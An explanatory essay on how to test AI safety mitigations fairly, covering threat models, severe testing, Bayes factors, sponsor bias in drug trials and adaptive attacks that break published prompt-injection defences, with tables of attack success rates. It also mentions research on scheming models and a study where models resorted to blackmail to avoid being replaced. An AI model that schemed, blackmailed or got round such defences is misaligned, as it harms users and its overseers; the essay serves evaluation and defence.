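# Designing fair tests of whether an AI safety mitigation works

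## What a test of a mitigation has to show

A safety mitigation is any measure meant to reduce harmful behaviour by an AI system. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, place filters in front of them, add instructions to their prompts and close the accounts of people who abuse them. Researchers usually call a mitigation a defence when it is meant to stop a human or automated attacker. Some developers now cite their mitigations to justify releasing models that could otherwise give real help to a criminal. The usual test of a mitigation is red-teaming, in which a group of people or programs attacks the system and reports what happened.

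Red-team results are harder to interpret than they seem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from leading models, but that red teams also sometimes miss vulnerabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. Each of these choices can bias the result towards what the person making it hoped to find.

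### One filter, four claims

Suppose a company says that its chatbot's filter works. The filter is a small program that reads each request and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. To test the company's claim, a tester first has to write down a threat model, which states who might cause the harm, what they want, what they know and what they can do. In this case, the threat model might describe a person with no scientific training who wants instructions for making a poison and has a free account, a spare weekend and no inside knowledge of the filter. An attack is any attempt to get such instructions from the chatbot despite the filter. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that the attack achieves, under a stated rule for counting attempts.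 The tester also needs a baseline to compare this rate with, most simply the rate for the same chatbot with the filter switched off.

Suppose a tester picks 100 harmful goals, and the attack achieves 60 of them with the filter off and 20 with it on. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim about such results. Someone who says that 20 is less than 60 is describing this test. Someone who says the filter would also cut the success rate for other goals and other attackers of the same kind is making an inference about a quantity nobody has observed directly, which statisticians call the estimand. Someone who says the filter makes the chatbot safer is making an evaluation, which holds only if the success rate captures what people mean by safety. The paper draws a comparison with a clinical trial in which 65 percent of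 patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. Anyone who calls the new treatment superior is predicting that other patients will do better too, and is also judging its side effects and cost. Filters have side effects as well, above all over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests.

"The filter works" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different test. The weakest claim is that the filter is better than no filter, which the drop from 60 to 20 supports. A buyer would also want to know whether it beats something cheaper. If adding one sentence to the chatbot's instructions brings the 60 down to 22, hardly anyone should pay for the filter, even though it is better than no filter.

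The company may instead claim that the filter withstands a particular attacker. Then the unfiltered chatbot matters less than whether the attack in the test is as strong as the attacker in the threat model. If 20 out of 100 attempts succeeded, the filter would now appear to have failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommend that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, and preferably also which threat actors they have in mind and what they assume.

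Deciding whether the filter is good enough to deploy also requires estimating how much harm would still get through. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an invented case in which the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. Members of a red team try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many each member gets answered over time. The developer uses these records, and an estimate of how long novices are willing to keep trying, to calculate the expected harm if the assistant is released with the safeguard. The developer then subtracts the harm expected if the assistant did not exist and compares the difference with a threshold. A safeguard can meet that standard even if people sometimes break it, provided that breaking it takes long enough to deter most novices.

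### Severe tests

It is easy to run a test that a mitigation will pass. In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudoscience, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) complained that supporters of nearly any theory can find confirmations if they look for them. Popper thought a confirmation should count only when the theory had made a prediction that could have turned out false. Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that stars near the sun would seem to shift position during an eclipse, and the absence of a shift in 1919 would have refuted it. Followers of Alfred Adler's psychology, by contrast, could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one by the same feelings of inferiority, so no behaviour could count against their theory.

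The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, turned this into a requirement on tests. A severe test of a claim is one that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. If the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test". One of Mayo's examples is a Duke University model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would suit which cancer patient. Over 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. The developers had removed more than half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance. The equivalent for the filter would be to test it only on requests it was trained on, or on an attack that the company already knew it could stop. *Falsifying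 Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's standard to predictive software, using a procedure that an algorithm will very probably fail if it has the flaw in question.

Bayesian statisticians get to a similar place by treating evidence as a ratio. A result supports a claim to the extent that the result is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. With "odds" meaning the probability that the filter is good divided by the probability that it is poor, the rule is:

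odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result if the filter is good) / P(result if the filter is poor)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. When it equals 1, the result leaves belief where it was.

Suppose someone thinks a filter is equally likely to be good or poor. A tester tries a weak attack, which would beat a poor filter 10 percent of the time and a good one 2 percent of the time, and it fails. The attack had a 98 percent chance of failing against a good filter and a 90 percent chance against a poor one. The ratio of these is about 1.09, so belief that the filter is good rises only from 50 to 52 percent. If the tester instead used an attack that beats poor filters 90 percent of the time and good ones 10 percent, a failure would give a ratio of 9 and raise that belief from 50 to 90 percent. The weak attack would have to fail about 26 independent times to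 raise it as much.

| Attack | Chance of beating a poor filter | Chance of beating a good filter | Belief that the filter is good if the attack fails | Belief that the filter is good if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 2% | 52% | 17% |
| Strong and discriminating | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Strong against everything | 90% | 85% | 60% | 49% |

The bottom row shows how critics of mitigations can read too much into a successful attack. An attack that beats nearly every filter will probably beat this one too, so its success is almost no evidence of which kind of filter was tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the probabilities in the two lower rows as illustrations and concludes that an attack's value as evidence depends on how well it separates safe systems from unsafe ones, which a high success rate alone does not show.

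The same arithmetic applies to a fixed list of harmful prompts. If a model is equally likely to answer harmfully to 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent of prompts, Kaur's figures imply that 520 prompts without a harmful answer raise the probability of the lower rate only to about 56 percent. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the same result raises it to 93 percent.

In practice, the hard part is finding the probabilities. Kaur recommends that testers measure how often their attack succeeds on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. She observes that almost no laboratory reports this figure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this way of weighing evidence to a real case, Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The two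 reviewers who tried the method said that it forced them to examine the evidence properly but that its outputs were not directly useful.

Mayo and the Bayesians also disagree about what severity is. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) discusses Mayo's example of a water plant whose cooling system leaks water into the ecosystem. Normal discharge is 150 degrees Fahrenheit, 153 is an emergency, and 100 measurements average 152 with a standard error of 1. If the true temperature were 153, an average of 152 or lower would occur only 16 percent of the time, so on Mayo's calculation there is no good evidence that the water has passed 153. But the calculation gives the same answer if the normal temperature is 100, when any sensible operator would raise the alarm. Van Dongen and colleagues conclude that a test can be severe only relative to a named alternative.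 They concede that a Bayes factor stays the same whether the experimenters fixed the number of trials in advance or stopped when they liked, so they place severity in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. Their complaint seems right for mitigations, because the claim that a filter works is too vague to test without a named alternative.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a test result that leads people to conclude that a mitigation works when it does not. The company then releases the chatbot, someone gets the instructions for the poison, and the staff are less watchful than they would have been without a test. A test can easily produce a false pass when the harm is rare. Kaur calculates that a model that answers harmfully once in a thousand prompts has a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts.

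The opposite mistake is a false failure, in which people conclude that a mitigation does not work when it does work for its stated purpose. The company then drops a useful filter or pays for a more expensive one, and in the meantime requests that the old filter would have caught go through. This can happen when testers hold a mitigation to a standard that nobody claimed for it, such as by giving experts a month to defeat a filter meant to stop novices who have a weekend. It can also happen when the test never reaches the conditions in which the mitigation matters. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers' voyages unless the ship sinks. A back-up filter will likewise look useless if the main defence holds throughout the test.

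The amount of evidence required for a pass should depend on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Let L be the harm of the first mistake divided by the harm of the second. Under Kaur's rule, a decision-maker should deploy only when the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. Someone who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds therefore needs evidence that lowers those odds by a factor of 100. One failure of the strong and discriminating attack lowers them by a factor of 9, two independent failures by 81, and three by 729, so three are needed. If the worst that can get past the filter is bad language, L might be 2, and a single failed attack would be enough.

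### What one successful attack refutes

"No attacker in the threat model can get past the filter" is a universal claim. One successful attack refutes it, but no finite number of failed attacks can prove it, because the next attack may work. A successful attack also proves the existential claim that some attacker in the threat model can get past the filter, which no number of failed attacks can refute. In computer security, Herley argues, people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure. This is awkward for safety research, whose task, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), is to give evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent.

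Many useful claims are neither universal nor existential. "The filter halves the attack success rate" is a claim about a proportion, so a single successful attack does not refute it. Twenty successes in 100 attempts are also consistent with the claim if the attack succeeded 60 times in 100 without the filter. To refute it, a tester must measure the success rate without the filter and run enough trials to distinguish a halving from no change. Whether breaking a mitigation refutes the developer's claim therefore depends on what the developer claimed, which is worth checking before judging the result.

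People who claim that a mitigation improves safety can always explain away a failed test. If the tester sees no difference between filter on and filter off, the company can reply that the filter would have helped against other attackers. Herley's remedy is to state beforehand the precise conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, since nobody can ever show that the attacker in the test was motivated enough. Popper objected in the same way to supporters who reinterpret a theory after a failed prediction, because this can always save the theory but makes it worth less. Critics of a mitigation can likewise explain away a failed attack by saying that someone with more money would have got through, which is true of almost any defence.

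### What makes a test fair

A test of a mitigation is fair if it could go either way and if both sides could have accepted its rules in advance.

A test can come out "either way" if each outcome is a live possibility and would change a reasonable person's mind, even if the two are not equally likely. Van Dongen and colleagues set the same requirement for any test between rival theories, whose outcome should favour one and contradict the other, or the reverse. Of the attacks in the table, only the strong and discriminating one comes close to meeting this standard. If we assume the filter has a 50 percent chance of working, the weak attack would fail 94 percent of the time, so a company that chose it could be nearly sure of a favourable result. The attack that is strong against everything would succeed about 88 percent of the time, so a critic who chose it could be fairly sure of an unfavourable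 one.

The condition about rules covers everything the tester decides: the threat model, the judge, the baseline, the result that will count as failure, and the attack budget, meaning the attempts, computing power, time, expertise and information that the attacker may use. The two sides need not have met, as long as the side that lost would not have objected to any of these choices before the results came in. In the chatbot example, the company would object to a month of attacks by experts with inside knowledge, and a critic would object to a list of requests that the company had picked. Both could probably accept a weekend of attempts by people somewhat more skilled than the novices they stand in for, on 100 goals chosen by an outsider, with a pass mark of ten successes agreed in advance.

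## How the wish to confirm or refute shapes a study

In many tests of mitigations, one team makes all the choices without agreeing on rules with the other side. That team has often built the mitigation or set out to break it. Its members can have a defensible reason for each choice and still get the result they hoped for.

### From hope to result

In the chatbot filter example, the company's engineers have to decide which harmful requests to try, and they will probably think first of the kinds they designed the filter to catch. A critic would start with the kinds that got past earlier filters. Both lists are reasonable, but the filter will look better on the engineers' list.

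The engineers also decide when to stop tuning. Suppose the filter is useless, so the attack succeeds 60 percent of the time with or without it. In a test on 20 goals, the engineers should expect 12 successes, but they will see nine or fewer about 13 percent of the time by luck alone. If they see 12, they adjust a setting and test again on 20 new goals. If they see nine or fewer, they stop, because the filter seems to work. If they are willing to try five settings, all equally useless, they have a 49 percent chance of seeing nine or fewer at least once. A critic who tries five variations on an attack, none better than the original, likewise has a 49 percent chance that at least one will succeed 15 or more times out of 20.

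People also look for mistakes mainly when a result disappoints them. If the filter blocks almost nothing, an engineer will check whether someone forgot to switch it on, but is more likely to write up the result if the filter blocks almost everything. Suppose the test software contains ten mistakes, five that each raise the measured success rate by two points and five that each lower it by two, so that together they cancel out. An engineer who investigates only disappointing results will tend to fix the five that lower the rate. Each of those fixes is correct, but the five remaining mistakes will then make the filter look ten points better than it is.

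Testers also have to decide how to count attempts with no clear result. If 20 attempts out of 100 succeed, 60 fail and 20 time out, the success rate is 20 percent if the timeouts count as failures and 25 percent if they are left out. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about 30 choices that can affect the results of experiments on AI models, including which version of a model to use, how much computing to allow in each condition and whether to retry after a refusal. Methodologists call these researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible choices that researchers can make, knowingly or not, in favour of one result.

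Finally, the team decides whether to publish. A company that finds its filter useless has little reason to publish that result, and a researcher who attacks the filter for a month without success may have no result that a conference would accept. If 20 groups attack the filter and only the one that breaks it publishes, readers will learn correctly that someone can break it, but they will think it is much easier to break than it is.

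### Drug trials and who pays for them

Medicine has better evidence than AI on how much this matters, because rival companies have paid for trials of the same drugs. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Drug companies had helped to fund 33 of them. The researchers took 30 abstracts from these 33, replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", removed the doses and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors did not know who had funded the trials, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts.

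Some of these trials compared the same two drugs and reached opposite conclusions. According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*, Eli Lilly funded five trials of its olanzapine against Janssen's risperidone, and all five favoured olanzapine. Janssen funded four, and three favoured risperidone.

When Heres and colleagues read the full reports, they found many small choices that could have helped the sponsor. Several trials sponsored by risperidone's competitors allowed risperidone doses of up to 12 milligrams a day, although earlier studies had found that more than 8 brought extra side effects and no extra benefit. Janssen, which makes risperidone, used 2 to 6 in its own trials. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20. Others judged a drug as good as its rival by a standard that required little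 more than 60 percent of the rival's effect. Some reports described the sponsor's favourable results in detail and put the unfavourable ones in a sentence near the end.

Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof that any of these choices changed a result. Someone would have to repeat a trial without the suspect choice to find out. The two authors who looked for sources of bias also knew who had sponsored each trial, so their expectations may have influenced what they found. They thought most of the problems were subtle and saw no attempt to mislead.

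A much larger body of evidence supports this. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 37 percent) and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed with their own results less often. The reviewers found no difference on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, except that company-funded studies were more often properly blinded, so a checklist of good procedure would not have caught the problem. Such a checklist can miss the choice of an inappropriate drug for comparison, a possibility Lexchin,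 Bero and colleagues had already raised in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003).

The pattern persists. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials that companies funded alone, and in 85 of 106 that they funded with others. These figures probably overstate the usual rate, since doctors may cite successful trials more.

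This evidence doesn't prove that money distorts results. A company sees early data on its own drug and may pay only for trials it has good reason to expect to win, which would produce a correlation between sponsorship and success without bias. That could explain Cochrane's figures, but it is a poor explanation for the olanzapine and risperidone results, because each drug can hardly be better than the other unless the trials differed in doses or patients, which the sponsors chose. Even for those trials, nobody can say how much each choice contributed, or conclude from a sponsor's name that a particular trial is wrong.

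### Believing in a therapy

Researchers can favour a result even when they have no financial interest in it. In studies of psychotherapy, "allegiance" means a researcher's belief that one therapy is better than others, often because the researcher invented it or trained in it. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and their studies' results, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in results. The strength of the correlation also depended on the meta-analysts' own belief that allegiance causes bias.

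One objection is that researchers may believe in a therapy because it works. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this by looking only at treatments they took to be equally good, which were different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. If researchers favored therapies only because they worked better, their allegiance should not have predicted outcomes in these 29 comparisons, but it explained 12 percent of the variation. The test depends on the therapies really being equal.

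It also leaves open how allegiance affects the results. An enthusiast may train therapists better, in which case patients in that trial really do recover more, but patients elsewhere will not. Similarly, if a filter's inventor spends a week adjusting it to the chatbot in the test, the protection is real, but a customer who installs the filter in an afternoon could get less.

*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials. Within each meta-analysis, it compared trials whose authors had an allegiance to the therapy with trials whose authors did not. On average, the odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in the allegiant trials (95 percent interval 1.03 to 1.66). It was 2.39 times as large when an author had both developed the therapy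 and trained or supervised the therapists. The study found no clear effect of allegiance for cognitive behavioural therapy.

Dragioti and colleagues also separated the trials in which someone checked that the therapists had delivered the therapy as described. The ratio was 0.99 in those trials, or no effect of allegiance, compared with 1.54 where nobody had checked. Such checks may help control bias, but the intervals for the two figures overlap a good deal, so chance could explain the difference.

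### Attack papers and defence papers

AI security researchers with no product to sell still need to publish, and Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards them more for breaking systems than for protecting them. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers (surveys that organise an area of security research) into attacks and defences. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers.

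| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

The ratio of attack to defence papers also varies among AI conferences. CVPR, a computer vision conference, had 4.64 attack papers for every defence paper, while NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest general machine learning conferences, had more defence papers than attack papers. If reviewers do favour attacks, they do so only in some communities.

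The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which surveys are included. Counting duplicates, the 16 surveys cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One survey, on attacks by people who cannot see inside the model, cites 172 attacks and only 5 defences, and without it the ratio falls to 1.10. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 162 defences and 19 attacks, and without it the ratio rises to 1.92. Anyone who wanted a lower or higher ratio could find a respectable reason to leave out one of these surveys. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how surveys represent the field and do not measure its total output. In a further 15 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15.

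Zhang's main explanation is that people hold attacks to a lower standard than defences. An attack can count as a success if it beats one version of one model in favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less useful.

Some of this difference is fair, since it is harder to show that a defence stops every attacker than that one attack works. The complaint is stronger when attack papers claim more than a single success. Zhang cites a survey of attacks that reconstruct people's private data from the updates their devices send while jointly training a model. These attacks tend to work best when each update comes from a single example, so success in that setting is weak evidence of a danger in practice. Researchers who claim either a practical danger or practical protection should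 have to test that claim in practical conditions.

Other parts of Zhang's evidence fit the argument less well. Zhang mentions a survey that criticises researchers for testing defences against attackers who are too weak and attacks that do not adapt to the defence, but both faults would normally make defences look better than they are. A count of published papers also cannot show what standards reviewers apply, because that would require comparing how often conferences reject attack and defence papers of similar quality.

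Zhang considers two replies to the concern that defence research is neglected. The first is that the present balance between attack and defence research may be right, because researchers have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, and attack research sometimes shows that a threat is smaller than people feared. Zhang accepts this for new areas but not for old ones, and points out that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when an early-stage gap should have narrowed. The second is that there are enough papers about defences but too few defences in use, since many are slow, expensive or hard to install. Zhang partly agrees. Companies also keep some defences secret, so defence may be less neglected than the published record suggests, but Zhang objects that other researchers cannot learn from or check defences they never see.

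Companies have their own reasons for choosing which safety results to publish. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how often a model behaves harmfully. One thought that companies often publicise such benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Those working in industry said they relied on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback for real decisions. Five interviews cannot establish how common this is, but if it is common, outsiders mostly see results from the tests that matter least to the company.

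### One experiment, 2,430 ways

Vaccaro examined how far apart the results of one experiment can be when researchers vary only the choices open to them. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. For example, people who have just seen a high number tend to guess higher.

The experiment used nine models, three versions of the background instructions, three distances between the irrelevant number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions, and two rules for extreme answers (keep them or drop them). These combine to give 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each version, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero when the number has no effect and positive when the number pulls the estimate towards itself. Humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged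 from below zero, where the number pushed estimates away, to above 1.

A researcher could therefore use real data to support the conclusion that language models show human-like anchoring, that they show none, or that they show the reverse. The researcher could even report the same effect in three models from different companies, which would look like a careful check, after picking those three from a larger set in which most results were different.

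Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether models really show anchoring. Some of the spread is probably genuine, since the nine models may behave differently, and it isn't misleading to report a result for one model if the researcher claims it only for that model. The simulation doesn't measure how often researchers pick and choose in this way, but it shows how much freedom they have to do so. A test of a filter offers similar freedom. Five attacks, four lists of goals, three judges, three ways of treating timeouts and two versions of the chatbot make 360 possible tests.

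A psychologist who wants to repeat an experiment must recruit and pay new participants, but Vaccaro estimates that running another version of an experiment on AI models takes seconds and costs pennies. Researchers can therefore try many versions, and readers usually see only the one in the paper, so Vaccaro wants researchers to register their plans beforehand.

### Apes and scheming models

Hopes can also affect how researchers interpret what they see. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of research on scheming, where a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. It argues that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had too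 little theory, and that research on scheming risked the same mistakes.

A trainer who has spent years hoping that a chimpanzee will talk may remember the one apt sign and forget hundreds of meaningless ones. Researchers testing a mitigation can make the same mistake. A transcript in which a model appears to plan a deception is striking, but its value as evidence depends on how many transcripts the researchers read to find it, and on what the model writes in a similar situation where it has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone.

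Researchers who study scheming have responded to criticism of their work. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes two Anthropic researchers who worked on a study in which models resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. Lynch described closing off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best, but noted that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger wrote that the team had been very open that this was a stress test and did not represent normal use. He also thought that researchers were not necessarily to blame when others misread their results. Other researchers defended the rigour of their own work and objected to criticism that seemed to cover everyone.

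In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne reports that some people welcomed the critique as a summary of problems they had noticed for years, while others said privately that it missed the point. Mayne finds it hard to dispute the critique's main recommendations, which are that researchers should have control conditions, define what they are testing, and avoid relying on anecdotes or exaggerating. Mayne suspects the disagreement is about how far existing studies fall short of these standards.

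Lynch's method is a sound way to find out whether a model will ever resort to blackmail, but a poor way to find out how often models do so, because the researchers kept changing the scenario until it happened. It can also mislead people who test mitigations. If researchers had to adjust a scenario carefully before the model misbehaved, almost any change might stop the misbehaviour, including an irrelevant sentence in the instructions. A mitigation tested only in that scenario could look effective just because it changed something.

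### Putting interested testers to work

Judging by the drug trials, leaving testing to people with no stake in the result would have drawbacks. Heres and colleagues note that company-funded trials are often better run than independent ones, with regular audits and researchers who know the drug in detail. Independent trials are often too small to detect a difference between two drugs. In the nine that Heres and colleagues found, the groups ranged from 9 to 113 patients.

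The people who built a filter know things about it that an outsider might take months to discover, such as which kinds of request it handled badly during development. Attackers who want to beat it have much more reason than a neutral tester on a fixed fee to keep trying after the obvious attempts fail.

People without preferences are also hard to find. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025) treats allegiance as an ordinary tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and cites research suggesting that its effect may shrink when researchers acknowledge it. It also describes trials in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side's treatment, so that no therapy has to compete in a version designed by people who expect it to lose. Heres and colleagues similarly propose that a company testing its drug against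 a rival's could ask the rival to suggest the dose, since the manufacturer knows its own drug best.

For the chatbot, the company would set up the filter and a critic would choose the attacks, within the agreed budget. This prevents later complaints from the company that someone installed its filter badly, or from the critic that the attacks were feeble. Neither of them should decide what to do about timeouts or when to stop testing, because wanting a particular result does not improve those decisions. It would also help if the company told the critic where it thinks the filter is weakest. It has little reason to volunteer that, so the rules would have to require it.

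## Choosing an attack that is strong enough and within the rules

A critic choosing attacks for the chatbot's filter could start with a static test set, which is a fixed list of attacks gathered before the test. Researchers have published large collections of requests that once got harmful answers from some model, and a program can send a few hundred of them to the chatbot overnight. A static test set is easy to run, and two companies can use the same one and compare results, but it favours the mitigation, often by a lot.

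### Why a fixed list favours the mitigation

The company's engineers may have trained the filter on the list, or on one like it. The people who wrote the attacks also developed them against some other system. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the effect of switching targets. They had three AI models attack one another and saved 62 successful attack sequences. When replayed, a sequence succeeded in 67 percent of trials against the model it had originally beaten, but in only 12 percent against the other two. A new model could therefore look several times safer than an old one just because nobody had attacked it yet. The rate varied widely between models, though, and sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 72 percent of trials.

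A real attacker can read a refusal and try something else. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted in light of how the particular mitigation works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker should start only when the defence is complete, and that only the threat model should restrict what the attacker does. If the developers then change the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and a new one is needed.

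Fixed lists of attacks are still useful, though they can show that a filter is bad much more easily than they can show that one is good. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes them as valuable for a first measure of how vulnerable a system is, but warns that they leave out what a well-resourced attacker would do next. When an attack from a public list succeeds, the result is hard to dismiss, because anyone could have downloaded the attack.

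### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers first learned this from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Hundreds of papers have proposed defences, and later attacks have broken most of them.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist for testing such defences. They point out that random testing can easily miss a rare failure that an attacker will go looking for. They ask people who build a defence to try as hard as they can to show that it does not work. Running well-known attacks at their usual settings doesn't meet this standard, because other researchers tuned those settings against older defences. Two researchers had earlier tested defences against attackers who did not know about them, purely to show that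 some defences failed even then. According to the checklist, they came to regret not making that purpose clear, and asked others to stop citing their earlier paper in support of such weak tests.

The advice had an effect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all of the original papers had reported adaptive tests. Often the builders had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering what to change for their own. The attacks that worked were usually simpler and needed no new techniques. Builders can therefore call a test adaptive even when they have made little effort to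 break their defence.

Tramèr and colleagues also took precautions against their own bias. They reported on every defence they first selected, tested each one under the threat model its builders had stated, and contacted the builders before submitting the paper. One group did not reply, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked. The team chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample, and the team did not conclude that those ideas were worthless.

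### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to fixed lists of attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) names several papers that claimed their defenses worked after trying only a few existing attacks, or without trying any adaptive attack. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI system will read, hoping the system will obey them.

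*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or users who want harmful answers. The defences included extra instructions, extra training, filters and checks that rely on a secret. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised most of the rates above 90 percent. The success rate against one specially trained model rose from 2 to 96 percent.

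The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who together beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and an automated attack tried, the people together beat all 29 and the automated attack beat 69 percent. This comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the automated attack had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. One beat 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

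The 12 success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and mostly kept each original paper's tasks and measures. They also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. Nor does the study show that every kind of defence fails. Its main automated tests left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

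An appendix reports how well the automated attack worked against several models with and without each defence, and the results are more mixed than the headline figure. The table shows two of these models. The fixed attack is a standard one from AgentDojo, a widely used set of tasks for testing AI agents.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
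|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini, two defences looked perfect against the fixed attack but failed most of the time against the adaptive one. However, the adaptive attack beat the undefended Gemini every time, so it was close to an attack that is strong against everything. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the adaptive attack's success rate by more than 25 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues think a bigger budget would also beat GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

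### Adaptive tests in 2026

Some newer defences work outside the model. They let the model read anything, but a separate program checks each action it tries to take against a set of rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, called Progent, on a small open model. A standard attack succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time.

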